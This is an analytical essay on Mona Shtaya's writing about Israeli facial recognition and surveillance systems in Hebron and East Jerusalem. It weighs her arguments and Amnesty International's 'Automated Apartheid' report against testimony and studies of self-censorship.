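# Mona Shtaya on Israeli AI surveillance and facial recognition in the West Bank

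## Mona Shtaya and the surveillance systems she writes about

Mona Shtaya is a Palestinian digital rights advocate who writes about the cameras, facial recognition software and databases with which Israel monitors Palestinians. The best documented of these systems are in the occupied West Bank, in Hebron, where the Israeli army runs them, and in East Jerusalem, where the Israeli police do. Much of what the public knows about them comes from former soldiers, who began describing them to journalists and human rights groups around 2020.

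Shtaya came to the subject through 7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, a Palestinian digital rights group. She was its advocacy advisor when Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network, interviewed her about Israeli surveillance in late 2021, and she was also its advocacy and communications manager. Pearls and Irritations' *Mona Shtaya* (September 2024) lists her as campaigns and partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa, and corporate engagement lead, at the campaign group Digital Action. It also lists her as a non-resident scholar at the Middle East Institute, a research institute in Washington. Two undated profiles include both posts but differ on whether she is still a fellow of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy. The Middle East Institute's *Mona Shtaya* lists her as a current fellow, while Front Line Defenders' *Mona Shtaya* lists her as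 a former one, which is probably right, since the 2024 biography omits the fellowship. Her fellowship at the Migration and Technology Monitor was for 2024, and that year's fellows have since chosen their successors.

### Who governs, and what the software does

A 1997 agreement divided Hebron into H1, which the Palestinian Authority administers, and H2, which the Israeli army controls. About 33,000 Palestinians and some 800 Israeli settlers live in H2. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), the fullest public account of Hebron's surveillance systems, explains that the Civil Administration, a body under Israel's Ministry of Defence, oversees the Palestinians of H2 and handles their work and travel permits. In East Jerusalem, by contrast, the Israeli police enforce Israeli law. Israel annexed East Jerusalem after the 1967 war, a step Amnesty considers illegal.

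In both places the systems perform one-to-many identification, in which the software searches a whole database to find out whose face it has been given. The more familiar use of facial recognition is one-to-one, as at an airport gate, where the software only checks whether a traveller matches the photograph in a passport. Palestinians also encounter one-to-one checks. NPR's *Face Recognition Lets Palestinians Cross Israeli Checkposts Fast, But Raises Concerns* (2019) described workers on their way into Israel who put an electronic identity card on a sensor and looked into a small camera before the panels opened. The system was checking that each worker was the person named on the card. One-to-many search can identify people without a card, and it has more room for error because every face in the database is another chance of a false match.

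Such a search can only find people whose faces are already on file. Adding someone to the file is called biometric enrolment. The workers NPR described knew when they were enrolled, because an Israeli military office took their photographs and fingerprints when they applied for a permit. In Hebron, a soldier on patrol can enrol someone, and so can a checkpoint camera, in which case the person may never find out.

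### Mabat 2000

The oldest system is Mabat (Hebrew for "gaze"), the police camera network in Jerusalem's Old City, which started in 2000. Shtaya traces its growth through government spending in *Nowhere to hide* (2022), an article for the Middle East Institute. A cabinet resolution of June 2014 called for more cameras in Jerusalem, and the state set aside 48.9 million shekels (about $15 million) for them in 2015. Shtaya cites Jerusalem Municipality figures that the city has 1,000 cameras that can identify objects, 10% of which connect to servers that can analyse the data. Some cameras can read the licence plates of moving cars.

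The hundred or so cameras backed by servers do not necessarily recognise faces, since picking out a bag or a vehicle is a different task from recognising a person. The municipality's count also covers the city, while Mabat 2000 is the Old City's system. According to Amnesty, a 2018 upgrade allowed Mabat 2000 to support facial recognition. Amnesty could not say with certainty which companies supply the recognition tools, but it identified cameras in East Jerusalem made or sold by Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer, and TKH Security, a Dutch firm. Many of these models are sold with the ability to recognise faces, and Amnesty suspected that some of the cameras feed the police network.

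### Wolf Pack and Blue Wolf

The army's systems in Hebron became widely known in November 2021, when the Washington Post published an investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin. Her sources were six former soldiers. According to Daily Sabah, they spoke anonymously to the Post or to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation of army veterans that collects soldiers' testimonies.

The investigation exposed Wolf Pack, a military database about Palestinians in the West Bank. A profile can hold a person's photographs, address, relatives, permits and licence plate, and it shows whether the Israeli authorities want to arrest them. Shtaya writes that profiles also include education and a security rating. A former soldier who works for Breaking the Silence told Amnesty that, before troops had an app, a soldier who stopped someone would phone a "war room". An operator there looked up the person's name in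 the database and told the soldier to let them go or arrest them. People could wait a very long time for the answer.

It is uncertain how complete the database is. Shtaya writes that Wolf Pack "seeks to profile every Palestinian living in the West Bank", which describes an aim. Amnesty describes the purpose in nearly the same terms, but its footnote for that sentence leads back to Shtaya's article, so it does not independently confirm her account.

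Blue Wolf put the database on soldiers' phones, so they no longer had to call the war room. Dwoskin described how it works in a 2021 WNYC Studios radio interview, *Israeli Military Surveillance Program Targets And Monitors Palestinians Using Facial Recognition Technology*. A soldier photographs a passer-by and uploads the picture. If it matches one in the system, a profile comes up and flashes red for immediate arrest, yellow for detention or green to let the person pass. One soldier described the app to her as a secret Facebook for Palestinians. Shtaya used the same nickname when speaking to The Palestine Chronicle, and said the app gives soldiers an indication of how dangerous a person is.

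Filling the database took a lot of manual work. A first sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 told Breaking the Silence that his patrols had orders to collect ten faces. He would stop someone, say good morning, ask for an identity card, type in the number, and photograph the card and then the person. Nobody refused. "They can't say no," he said. He chose young men and left alone people such as a shopkeeper at work or an old woman outside her house. With women, he photographed only the card. Other soldiers were evidently less selective, because the Post's sources described photographing children and old people, and said soldiers forced older women who resisted to comply.

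The sergeant said his orders were for ten "matches". Soldiers use the word to mean that a person has attached a face to an identity number, and the machine can find the face only after someone has done this. He also said that before an arrest, his unit would type in the wanted man's name and number to see what he looked like, which involves no facial recognition.

Commanders turned collecting photographs into a contest. Dwoskin reported that the unit with the most pictures in a week could win a night off. Two testimonies that Breaking the Silence shared with Amnesty describe rankings of units inside the app, with a top score of apparently more than 1,000 faces in a week. In March 2022, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in *Israeli soldiers not allowed off shifts until they enter 50 Palestinian names* that commanders had recently told soldiers in the West Bank to enter the details and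 photographs of at least 50 Palestinians during every shift at a checkpoint or guard post. Anyone who fell short would stay on duty until he reached 50. A group of combat soldiers protested. One complained that enlarging the database had become their main mission, at the expense of protecting the public, and some felt that the work went against their conscience. Their commanders repeated the order. Soldiers told the newspaper that the order came out of a competition within Central Command, the army's regional command for the West Bank.

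A month later, Shtaya repeats the quota of 50 as a standing rule for Israeli soldiers. Haaretz had described it as a recent instruction, and the sergeant's target in 2020 was ten, so 50 was probably the quota for certain troops in early 2022. It is also uncertain when the army began using Blue Wolf. Shtaya and Amnesty say 2020, but Haaretz wrote in March 2022 that the army had used it for two and a half years, which suggests autumn 2019.

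The army told Haaretz that it could not discuss its operational and intelligence capabilities. When Amnesty published its report in May 2023, Israeli forces had not officially confirmed that they used facial recognition. They had acknowledged the Blue Wolf app in an instructional video for soldiers, which the Israeli news site Ynet reported in December 2021. The evidence that the app recognises faces comes from the soldiers, press reports and residents. One resident, an activist in Hebron, told Amnesty that soldiers scan his face with a phone and then change their behaviour towards him.

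### White Wolf

According to Global Voices' *Israel is using surveillance technology to subjugate and target Palestinians* (2024), Israeli settlers have their own app, White Wolf, which lets them search the database of Palestinians. If so, civilians have access to information that an occupying army has gathered about their neighbours. The evidence for White Wolf is much thinner than for the other systems, though. Amnesty's summary of the Hebron systems names Wolf Pack, Blue Wolf and Red Wolf, but not White Wolf. The same activist told Amnesty that settlers get information from soldiers and that this had made attacks on him much worse. He may be right, but soldiers can pass on information in conversation, so his account does not show that settlers used an app.

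### Red Wolf at Checkpoint 56

Amnesty made the name Red Wolf public in May 2023. The system is installed at checkpoints in Hebron, whereas soldiers use Blue Wolf on patrol. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, had already recorded facial recognition at some H2 checkpoints in 2019, and residents told Dwoskin in 2021 that for six or seven months soldiers had recognised them before they showed an identity card.

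Checkpoint 56 stands on Shuhada Street, between H2 and the H1 district of Bab al-Zawiyeh. It has two turnstiles, and Amnesty counted at least 24 cameras and other sensors on the outside. Palestinians from the H2 neighbourhood of Tel Rumeida use it to reach work, schools, shops and doctors, while settlers take other roads. A soldier who operated Red Wolf gave Breaking the Silence the clearest description of what happens inside such a checkpoint. He does not name his checkpoint, so details at Checkpoint 56 may differ. Amnesty writes that two other members of the military stationed in Hebron corroborated his account.

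Suppose a woman from Tel Rumeida enters the checkpoint on her way home. Cameras photograph her, about ten of them by the soldier's count. The software detects her face, displays it on the soldier's computer and searches for a match among its stored faces. If she comes through often, it has probably learned to recognize her, and the screen turns green before she has taken out her card. Two residents told Amnesty they had passed through this way without showing any document.

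If the software does not recognize her, she hands over the card and the soldier types in the number. Green means she may go on. Yellow means the system cannot identify her, and the soldier must call the District Coordination and Liaison office, a regional branch of the Civil Administration, which tells him what to do. Red means she is wanted, and the soldier locks the turnstile and calls for someone to take her away.

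Even on green, the soldier gives her whatever security check he chooses before pressing a button that releases the turnstile. Anyone who ignores him and walks on gets stuck in the turnstile.

The cameras photograph everyone who passes, and the soldier can also enrol someone by opening a picture afterwards and attaching an identity number to it. He called this teaching the system. After enough of these pairings, the software recognises the woman by itself. Soldiers in his battalion competed over this too, to see who could enter the most new names. Residents and aid workers told Amnesty that from 2019 soldiers also summoned people to Checkpoint 56 and took several pictures of each, and that those who refused lost access to their homes.

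In this soldier's experience, the software hardly ever stopped anyone. He never saw a red, which he attributed to wanted people taking other routes, and he never really had a yellow. The people he turned back had no identity card. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid Final Press Release* (2023) is more categorical, stating that a person with no entry in the system "will be denied passage", while the full report uses the more careful "may". A resident whom Amnesty calls Eyad does say that soldiers can tell people on their way home that their names are not in the database and refuse to let them pass. That fits the soldier's account if a yellow sometimes ends in refusal, or if soldiers use the database as an excuse. Neither testimony shows a machine turning people away on its own. Amnesty's statement that decisions "could be carried out automatically" comes after a report that five people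 suspected facial recognition determined whether they could pass.

The link between Red Wolf and Wolf Pack is also an inference. Amnesty sees a "high likelihood" that the two are connected, because Red Wolf shows soldiers the same sort of information and because Wolf Pack and the Blue Wolf pictures seem to be the main current sources of it. The red signal partly supports this idea. A checkpoint camera cannot detect that the army wants to arrest someone, so that information must come from another record, but Amnesty did not prove that the record is Wolf Pack.

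### How far the systems reach now

Amnesty studied only Hebron and East Jerusalem, and its evidence for Red Wolf comes from Hebron. The New Israel Fund, which finances Breaking the Silence, summarised the report as covering checkpoints "in Hebron and elsewhere in the West Bank", which is more than Amnesty had shown. Blue Wolf is clearly used more widely. Dwoskin and Haaretz both describe its use in other parts of the West Bank. In one testimony in Amnesty's report, soldiers at Gush Etzion Junction, north of Hebron, threatened Palestinians at gunpoint because the soldiers had no Blue Wolf phone to identify them with.

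Surveillance tightened after the Gaza war began in October 2023. A month into the war, Bennett (2023) reported on Tel Rumeida for WIRED in *Intensified Israeli Surveillance Has Put the West Bank on Lockdown*. In an AFP dispatch from February 2024, *West Bank Palestinians 'exhausted' by omnipresent Israeli surveillance*, Labadie (2024) quoted a woman living above another Hebron checkpoint, Abu al-Rish, who said that rotating cameras on a roof terrace followed her every move. Facial recognition also spread to Gaza. According to IAPP's *Israel establishes facial recognition program*, a summary of New York Times reporting, the army first used it there to look for Israeli hostages, then to find people with ties to Hamas and to catalogue Palestinian faces. The technology at times wrongly marked civilians as wanted militants.

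*Automated Apartheid* (Rooney, 2025), an October magazine article that borrows Amnesty's title, covers the more recent period. It reports that soldiers across the West Bank still carry phones with Blue Wolf and that checkpoint cameras still enroll unknown faces. It is less reliable on how the systems work. Rooney writes that Red Wolf takes human decision-making out of the process altogether, but a soldier still controls the turnstile with a button. He also names no source for his statement that the software has marked people red for attending demonstrations. He doesn't say how many checkpoints have facial recognition. Amnesty's figure of six in H2 came from a 2019 OCHA survey and was already four years old when Amnesty published it.

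## Shtaya's argument that surveillance is a means of control

In "Nowhere to hide", Shtaya argues that surveillance controls Palestinians largely by making them feel watched, and that this control continues even when no soldier is looking. The soldiers who described Hebron's systems mostly talked about collecting information, while Shtaya is more interested in how that collection affects the people photographed.

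Shtaya compares Israeli surveillance to the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed in the 18th century. A guard stands in a central tower surrounded by cells. The prisoners cannot tell when he is watching, so they behave well all the time. Shtaya quotes the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that this surveillance is "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its actions". In a 2022 interview with the online show Palestine Deep Dive, which The Palestine Chronicle wrote up, she said that Palestinians live in a "post-modern panopticon". Street cameras, spyware, social media monitoring and checkpoints replace the tower.

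Shtaya argues that Palestinians keep criticism and even ordinary opinions to themselves because they cannot tell when the Israeli authorities are watching. They also trust each other less and avoid attempts to organise, because they do not know who is listening. In her view, this lets the army control the population without having to watch anyone in particular.

Shtaya thinks surveillance is deliberately used as a means of control. She compares the cameras with an army practice called "demonstrating presence", in which soldiers patrol Palestinian communities just to be seen. She gave another example in her interview with Al-Shabaka. During the unrest of May 2021, worshippers at Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem received text messages that accused them of taking part in violence there and warned that they would be held accountable. The messages showed them that someone knew where they had been.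 Shtaya took the messages as evidence of GPS tracking, although a phone network can also roughly locate a phone from the masts it connects to.

Other parts of the system fit the comparison less well. Bentham's prisoners can see the tower, but the army can enrol people in Hebron without their knowledge. An army that only wanted to intimidate people would have little reason to do this secretly. Soldiers working to a quota were also filling a database, regardless of how the people they stopped felt about it.

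Shtaya explains the database through the work of Edward Said, the Palestinian-American literary scholar. In *Orientalism*, Said argued that knowing about subject peoples makes them easier to manage, writing that "knowledge gives power, more power requires more knowledge". This mechanism differs from Bentham's because a file on someone's relatives and permits is useful only if somebody opens it, whereas prisoners may discipline themselves even when the watchtower is empty. In the Al-Shabaka interview, Shtaya cited a Guardian report that Israel uses private information about gay people and women to intimidate them, and sometimes to get more information about their society. If so, trust would suffer, since a neighbour or cousin might be informing under pressure.

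### Do people change their behaviour?

Shtaya's main evidence that surveillance changes behaviour is a study of Wikipedia readers after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. She does not name the study, but her description fits Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016). A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or activity because they fear that someone is watching or will punish them. Penney chose 48 English-language articles that matched the terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He totalled their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014, though Shtaya describes these as searches.

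Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before the leaks to 2,249,095 afterwards. Penney calls this a drop of about 19.5%, though his figures work out at 19.0%. A comparison of averages can mislead if readership was already rising or falling, so he also fitted a regression to the monthly totals:

views = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × time since the leaks + error

β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the existing monthly trend, β₂ is the sudden change in June 2013, and β₃ is the change in the trend after that. The sudden change was a loss of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May. However, fighting in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014. When Penney removed that article, the loss shrank to 693,617 views, or 24%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092.

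Some of this fall probably had nothing to do with the subject of the articles, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole dropped by 15% at the same time. That leaves nine or ten percentage points that fear of surveillance could explain. Penney compared the terrorism articles with less sensitive ones to strengthen the inference, but he could not have a true control group because online surveillance might affect any reader. Even so, this is decent evidence that uncertainty about being watched leads to self-censorship. The readers had no sign that anyone was watching them in particular, but the news that someone might be apparently deterred some of them.

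Penney's readers could easily skip an encyclopaedia article, but a woman from Tel Rumeida has to pass the cameras at Checkpoint 56 to reach a doctor, so the effect of surveillance could be smaller in Hebron. It could also be larger, because soldiers there can detain people on the spot, while few of Penney's readers can have expected to be arrested. Page views are not enough to determine which, and they do not measure trust or political organisation. Shtaya suggests that Muslims might hesitate even to look up prayer times at a mosque, but she offers this as something one can reasonably imagine, not as a finding.

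Shtaya told Al-Shabaka about a woman in East Jerusalem who could not take off her hijab at home, and even slept in it, because she felt watched all the time. The testimony came from a report that 7amleh had published the week before, evidently *Intensification of Surveillance in East Jerusalem and Impact on Palestinian Residents’ Rights* (2021). "Nowhere to hide" changes the one woman to "some women in Jerusalem". Her account shows how deeply the feeling of being watched can affect private life, and Shtaya's argument does not depend on whether any camera could see into the woman's bedroom. But the account cannot show how common such fear is in Jerusalem or Hebron, and covering one's hair at home is not political self-censorship.

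According to TRT World, Umm Nasser, who lives above Hebron's Abu al-Rish checkpoint, said that people there had tried to cover the cameras with wood or fabric, but the army took the coverings off every time.

After the Gaza war began, researchers for 7amleh's *Intensification of Surveillance in East Jerusalem Since October 2023* (2024) interviewed 15 Palestinians from the city and surveyed another 502 through WhatsApp. In the survey, 41% said they censored their social media posts, and the same share said they censored their private messages. About 65% thought surveillance affected their freedom of expression online, and 62.5% thought it affected it offline. Yet 63% were not concerned at all about monitoring on social media.

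These answers are hard to reconcile. Some people may not have wanted to admit concern in a WhatsApp survey about surveillance. Others may have stopped posting anything risky long ago and have little left to worry about, which is roughly what Foucault would predict. Or perhaps most people are not very worried. Shtaya writes that people get used to monitoring and say they have nothing to hide. This makes her argument harder to test, because she can count both fear and indifference as effects of surveillance.

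The survey also cannot separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of punishment. Residents told 7amleh that police at checkpoints took people's phones, scrolled through their messages and arrested them over what they found. By May 2024, prosecutors had issued 109 indictments for incitement to terrorism against Jerusalemites, compared with 84 against Jerusalemites and Palestinian citizens of Israel combined between 2018 and 2022. All 15 interviewees said they avoided posting about the war because they feared employers, colleagues and classmates as well as the authorities. Their fears were more specific than the fear of an unseen guard, and mostly concerned their phones rather than street cameras.

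7amleh's report also gives an example of trust breaking down, though no state system was involved. According to a Palestinian student at Hadassah College, Jewish students there used fake profiles to pose as Palestinians and compiled a 55-page report of their classmates' posts for administrators. The college investigated and suspended some students.

But being watched does not always silence people. In 2021, activists used Facebook and Instagram to oppose the forced displacement of 28 Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. Hasan, Nazzal and Zidani (2025) interviewed 20 Palestinians about that period for *Beating Algorithmic Discrimination*. The interviewees felt that Israel, the Palestinian Authority, social media companies, employers and their own relatives were watching them. The activists among them kept posting anyway, changing their wording and images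 to get round the monitoring. The researchers mostly recruited people who had been active online, so they would have missed many who kept quiet. But millions of people used the campaign's hashtag, which counts against the idea that people who feel watched give up on organising. 7amleh found that international support and a mass movement in the city had helped to offset intimidation in 2021, but no longer did so after October 2023.

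The clearest accounts of people policing their own movements come from wartime Gaza. In Qantara's *A new era of automated violence*, a doctoral student describes groups breaking up and people walking apart as soon as they hear a drone. But they are afraid of being killed, and they know from the noise when to be careful, whereas prisoners in Bentham's panopticon never know when they are being watched.

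### Digital occupation

Shtaya told Al-Shabaka in late 2021 that the occupation is "not only on the ground" and applies to digital spaces too. Other writers call this "digital occupation", meaning that control of networks, data and cameras extends military occupation into digital life. The phrase does not appear in that interview or in "Nowhere to hide".

The media scholar Helga Tawil-Souri (2012) proposed the term "digital occupation" to describe Gaza after Israel's withdrawal in 2005. Even a landline call between Gaza City and Khan Yunis, both in the Gaza Strip, physically went through Israel. The Oslo II agreement of 1995 had recognised a Palestinian right to build an independent network, but Israel still decided which frequencies Palestinians could use and where they could install equipment. Tawil-Souri also blamed the Palestinian Authority, which had handed the network to a private company,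 PALTEL, so people got only the service they could pay for.

The phrase "digital occupation" reached a wider audience in December 2021 through *How to End Israel's Digital Occupation*, a Foreign Policy article by Brooking and Campbell (2021). They wrote that on the internet "the checkpoints disappear", and Palestinians can talk to relatives on the other side of a barrier and call themselves citizens of a state. They saw Israeli surveillance, pressure on pro-Palestinian speech abroad, and American social media companies as threats to that freedom. Tawil-Souri had started from nearly the opposite view, rejecting the idea that Gaza could be sealed on land and boundless online because Israel already controlled the network.

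In March 2022 the Middle East Institute and 7amleh used the phrase in the title of an online event they hosted, *Life Under Digital Occupation* (2022). Shtaya had ties to both organisations but is not among the listed speakers. Aouragh also uses the phrase in the subtitle of her chapter, *Resisting Cybercide, Strengthening Solidarity*.

Shtaya's account is closer to Tawil-Souri's. In 2022 she wrote that Israel was moving to 5G while the West Bank had 3G and Gaza only 2G, a gap she called "digital apartheid" in the Palestine Deep Dive interview. Older networks are slower and less secure, and she argued that Israel can violate Palestinians' privacy because everything runs on its infrastructure. This extends the panopticon argument from street cameras to phones, which are much harder to avoid.

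Shtaya states as fact that Israel can monitor every phone conversation in the West Bank and Gaza, and that it bugs every mobile device imported into Gaza through the Kerem Shalom crossing. Both claims come from Middle East Eye, whose source for the first was a former member of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Qantara reports that +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian later found that Israeli intelligence had stored millions of Palestinian calls on Microsoft's servers. This makes mass interception much more credible, but it is not evidence that Israel bugs imported phones.

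Shtaya writes that the Palestinian Authority also monitors Palestinians, to silence its opponents, and that social media companies collect their data for profit while no law protects their privacy. She also objects to what the companies remove. In 2022 Facebook took down the page of AlQastal, a Jerusalem news outlet, and restored it after 7amleh complained. So when someone in Ramallah deletes a post, the reason may be the Palestinian Authority or a platform's rules, not the Israeli army. In 7amleh's Jerusalem survey, 36.1% said they worried most about being watched by government authorities and 13.7% said family or friends, while 45.6% chose none of the options.

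### Unequal privacy

Shtaya also argues that Israel protects privacy selectively, depending on whose privacy is at stake. She writes that law enforcement officials proposed facial recognition cameras for public spaces in Israel, but the Israeli Cyber Authority opposed the plan and the Supreme Court struck it down, "presumably because Jewish citizens of Israel would have been affected".

This is a weak example as she presents it. She doesn't name or date the case, and it is unclear what the judges decided, since courts normally strike down laws or official decisions, not proposals. She is also guessing at the judges' motive, as "presumably" indicates. They might have had another objection, such as the police lacking legal authority. If the court did stop the plan, its ruling is evidence of what the judges thought about privacy, but the officials who wanted the cameras were evidently willing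 to film Jewish citizens.

Shtaya has better evidence of unequal treatment available. Israel's Basic Law on Human Dignity and Liberty protects privacy, and 7amleh lists further Israeli laws on databases, secret monitoring and computers. It says Israel systematically denies these protections to Palestinians. In Hebron the inequality is visible, because settlers do not have to use Checkpoint 56. Unequal treatment is harder to show in Jerusalem, because the cameras in the Old City film Jewish passers-by as well. It would have to lie in where the police put the cameras and what they do with the pictures.

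## Amnesty International's "Automated Apartheid" report and its relation to Shtaya's work

Shtaya wrote about Hebron and East Jerusalem mostly from press reports. Amnesty International sent researchers to both cities in May and June 2022, within weeks of her article. *Automated Apartheid*, published a year later, adds residents' testimony, some evidence of where the cameras are, and a legal argument that facial recognition helps Israel maintain a system of apartheid.

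### How Amnesty gathered its evidence

The researchers interviewed 21 people, 7 in Hebron and 14 in East Jerusalem, and collected further statements in early 2023. Breaking the Silence supplied soldiers' testimonies, including those of a commander and two officers who served in early 2022.

In East Jerusalem, the researchers walked from Sheikh Jarrah to Damascus Gate, the main northern entrance to the Old City, and then through the Old City, filming with a 360-degree camera. They estimated one or two CCTV cameras for every five metres they walked. Amnesty says the survey covered 10 square kilometres, which presumably describes the wider district, since the first walk was only about two kilometres long and the Old City is about one square kilometre. The estimate seems to include cameras on shops and houses, not only police cameras.

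Amnesty's video investigators verified 39 clips from social media. Fifteen show detentions in which surveillance technology appears to be in use. In one, an officer with a tablet asks a man to take off his cap while a colleague restrains him, which looks very much like an attempt to capture his face. Other clips show helmet and body cameras, which can film people without identifying them.

Amnesty decided at the outset not to contact Israeli officials, citing the risk of leaks and the danger to its researchers. But it wrote to the Israeli state on 19 April 2023, about two weeks before publication, and had received no answer when the report came out. It also judged a full camera survey too dangerous in Hebron, so readers cannot use the report to compare the two cities. In an interview excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The system learns to recognize you*, Amnesty acknowledged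 that its team "could not interrogate the software up close". It learned about Red Wolf from people who had operated the system or walked through it.

That is a reasonable way to study a secret military system, but accounts from seven residents cannot show how often the software stops anyone. Amnesty also chose places where others had already reported heavy surveillance, and many of its interviewees were activists or experts. The report is loosely edited in places. An activist says every soldier now carries facial recognition on a phone, but the summary dates this from 2021 and the main text from 2022. The published footnotes still contain queries to Amnesty's reviewers.

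### Movement and daily life in Hebron

Ahmed, a former aid worker born in Tel Rumeida, showed the researchers a spot a few metres from a bus stop, the furthest he can now go along the street. As a boy he cycled its whole length. According to the UN's humanitarian office, the detour around the closed part of Shuhada Street turns a walk of 100 to 200 metres into one of about three kilometres. Ahmed said older people find it especially hard in winter.

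The software did not cause this. The army was closing streets in Hebron to Palestinians long before Red Wolf, and Ahmed also blamed harassment and attacks by soldiers and settlers. According to two activists, surveillance has removed the leniency that soldiers sometimes showed. Residents used to get through Checkpoint 56 because a soldier was bored, knew them by sight or felt like letting them pass. Now they do not know whether they will be dealing with a person or with facial recognition. This is the report's most convincing account of what the technology itself has changed.

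The soldier who described Red Wolf said that when the computer can already recognize a man's face, "it makes the process shorter for him, in theory". Amnesty quotes this complication but does not discuss it. Both accounts could be true, since the system may get residents with clean records home sooner and also prevent those who relied on a soldier's leniency from getting home at all.

For activists the consequences can be much worse. In June 2022 a member of Youth Against Settlements, a Hebron protest group, was guiding foreign sympathisers around the city when a soldier approached them. The guide told Amnesty that the soldier then scanned his face with a phone, handcuffed him, took him into an abandoned house and threatened to kill him. If his account is accurate, the soldier probably learned who he was from the scan. That October, soldiers raided the group's centre and declared it a closed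 military zone, and for ten days only the owner could use the building. Cameras on a nearby army base and settlement helped to enforce the order.

### Protest and daily life in East Jerusalem

Neda, a recent graduate, used to drink coffee at Damascus Gate every afternoon. After the police crackdown of 2021, she went back three or four times and "acted very normal" whenever a policeman walked by, although she had done nothing wrong. Her behavior is close to the self-policing that Shtaya describes with the panopticon, although Neda was reacting to a policeman she could see.

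The gate was also a favourite place for demonstrations. A Palestinian journalist told Amnesty that protests there had clearly declined since Israeli forces built a checkpoint and watchtower in 2018, apart from the uprising of April and May 2021. He said protesters know the cameras will capture their faces and the police can arrest them later. He also described officers taking people into the police cabin and beating them, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to the cameras.

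Cameras can also provoke protest. In July 2017, after two Israeli police officers were killed, the authorities put metal detectors at the entrances to Al-Aqsa Mosque. Worshippers refused to walk through them and held a sit-in outside. The authorities replaced the detectors with smart cameras, and the protesters stayed until the cameras were gone too.

The best evidence of unequal treatment in Jerusalem comes from Silwan, a Palestinian neighbourhood south of the Old City where Israeli settlers have taken over homes. Ariel Caine, a researcher who worked with Amnesty, estimates that the number of cameras in the Wadi Hilweh area of Silwan rose from 60 in 2008 to 243 in December 2022. He found that they follow the spread of the settlement and the routes in and out of the City of David, an archaeological site run by a settler organisation. Some of the cameras belong to settlers, so their placement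 doesn't reflect police policy alone. Jawad Siyam, who directs a local information centre, put the number at over 500. Amnesty reports both figures without explaining the difference.

Siyam said the police often make no arrests during a protest and come back a few nights later for people whose faces they have identified. He added that young people in Silwan still protest, though some are afraid to do so near the settlement.

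Sara, another Silwan resident, lived within view of a pole of surveillance cameras. She stayed fully dressed at home and counted to ten before she said anything. In July 2021 young men burned the cameras, and life "became way easier". Her account resembles that of the woman in Shtaya's interview who slept in her hijab, but Sara also describes how life changed after the cameras stopped working. Her fear eased, which suggests that it had more to do with those particular cameras than with a general sense of being watched, though this is only one person's account.

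Amnesty has less evidence that Mabat 2000 recognises faces in practice. Its one specific example, from a news article, is a 20-year-old engineering student whom the system reportedly marked as a suspect before he reached the Muslim Quarter. Amnesty dates the article to November 2022 in the text and November 2018 in the footnote, and elsewhere cites it for a police statement from 2015. The incident may therefore have happened before the upgrade that made facial recognition possible.

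### Hikvision and TKH Security

Amnesty identified cameras by comparing its photographs with the manufacturers' marketing pictures. It found a TKH Security camera on police infrastructure near Damascus Gate. Caine's team recorded at least 37 Hikvision devices in Silwan, some belonging to the police and others to settlers. Hikvision advertises facial recognition with 90% accuracy for one of its product lines.

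Amnesty said it could not be certain who supplied the software. Matt Mahmoudi, who led its research, told the American news programme Democracy Now! that the developers of both Mabat 2000 and Red Wolf were unknown.

Hikvision did not answer Amnesty's letter. TKH's chief executive replied that the company had no direct business relationship with the Israeli security forces and had done no business with its Israeli distributor, Mal-Tech, since August 2019. Mal-Tech had become the distributor in July 2017, so cameras it sold over the next two years could still be installed in the Old City. TKH did not answer follow-up questions about which of its products Israeli forces use. Amnesty accuses both companies of selling cameras into a high-risk market without properly checking what buyers would do with them. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that either company runs the police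 system, which Amnesty does not allege.

### The legal argument

Under international criminal law, apartheid consists of inhumane acts, such as forcible transfer or the denial of basic rights, committed within an institutionalised regime in which one racial group systematically oppresses and dominates another, with the intent to maintain that regime. Amnesty treats Jewish Israelis and Palestinians as racial groups because it interprets the law as defining such groups by how the alleged perpetrators see them.

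*Automated Apartheid* starts from Amnesty's conclusion, in a February 2022 report, that Israel imposes apartheid on Palestinians. It summarises this finding without trying to prove it again, then adds that Palestinians are the only residents of H2 who have to use the checkpoints. Amnesty's visits and interviews support this, as does earlier work by the UN and Israeli human rights groups.

Amnesty also claims that the databases contain only Palestinians. It could not inspect them, so it relies on soldiers and the Washington Post. It becomes less careful about the databases later in the report. In the chapter on Hebron, it calls the link between Red Wolf and the other systems likely, but in the legal chapter it treats the link as fact. The claim that only Palestinians are in the databases is still plausible, because the army does not make settlers use the checkpoints and so has little reason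 to enrol them there.

Amnesty concludes from these premises that facial recognition helps to enforce apartheid by restricting Palestinians' movement and discouraging them from protesting. The new fieldwork supports the claims about checkpoints, movement and fear. The argument that an apartheid regime exists, and most of the argument that Israel intends to maintain it, come from the 2022 report. Someone who rejects that report could accept every interview in the new one and still reject the word "apartheid", but they would have to explain why a system that catalogues one population and exempts its neighbours is not discriminatory.

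The occupation of Hebron may explain why Israel treats settlers and Palestinians there differently. International humanitarian law allows an occupying power to treat its own citizens differently from the people it occupies, and sometimes requires it to. Amnesty accepts this, but says the exception does not cover treatment meant to maintain apartheid. This reply is circular for anyone who does not already accept Amnesty's 2022 finding of apartheid. Amnesty also has a better reply that does not depend on that finding: the army justifies surveillance in H2 by the need to protect settlers, whose presence is itself illegal.

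The argument fits East Jerusalem less well. Amnesty does not show that Mabat 2000 searches a database made up only of Palestinians, and Jewish residents walk past the same cameras in the Old City. For Jerusalem, Amnesty relies more on the illegality of the annexation and on Caine's map of Silwan. The map shows that cameras and settlements grew together, but it cannot prove Amnesty's allegation that the authorities put up cameras to drive Palestinians out.

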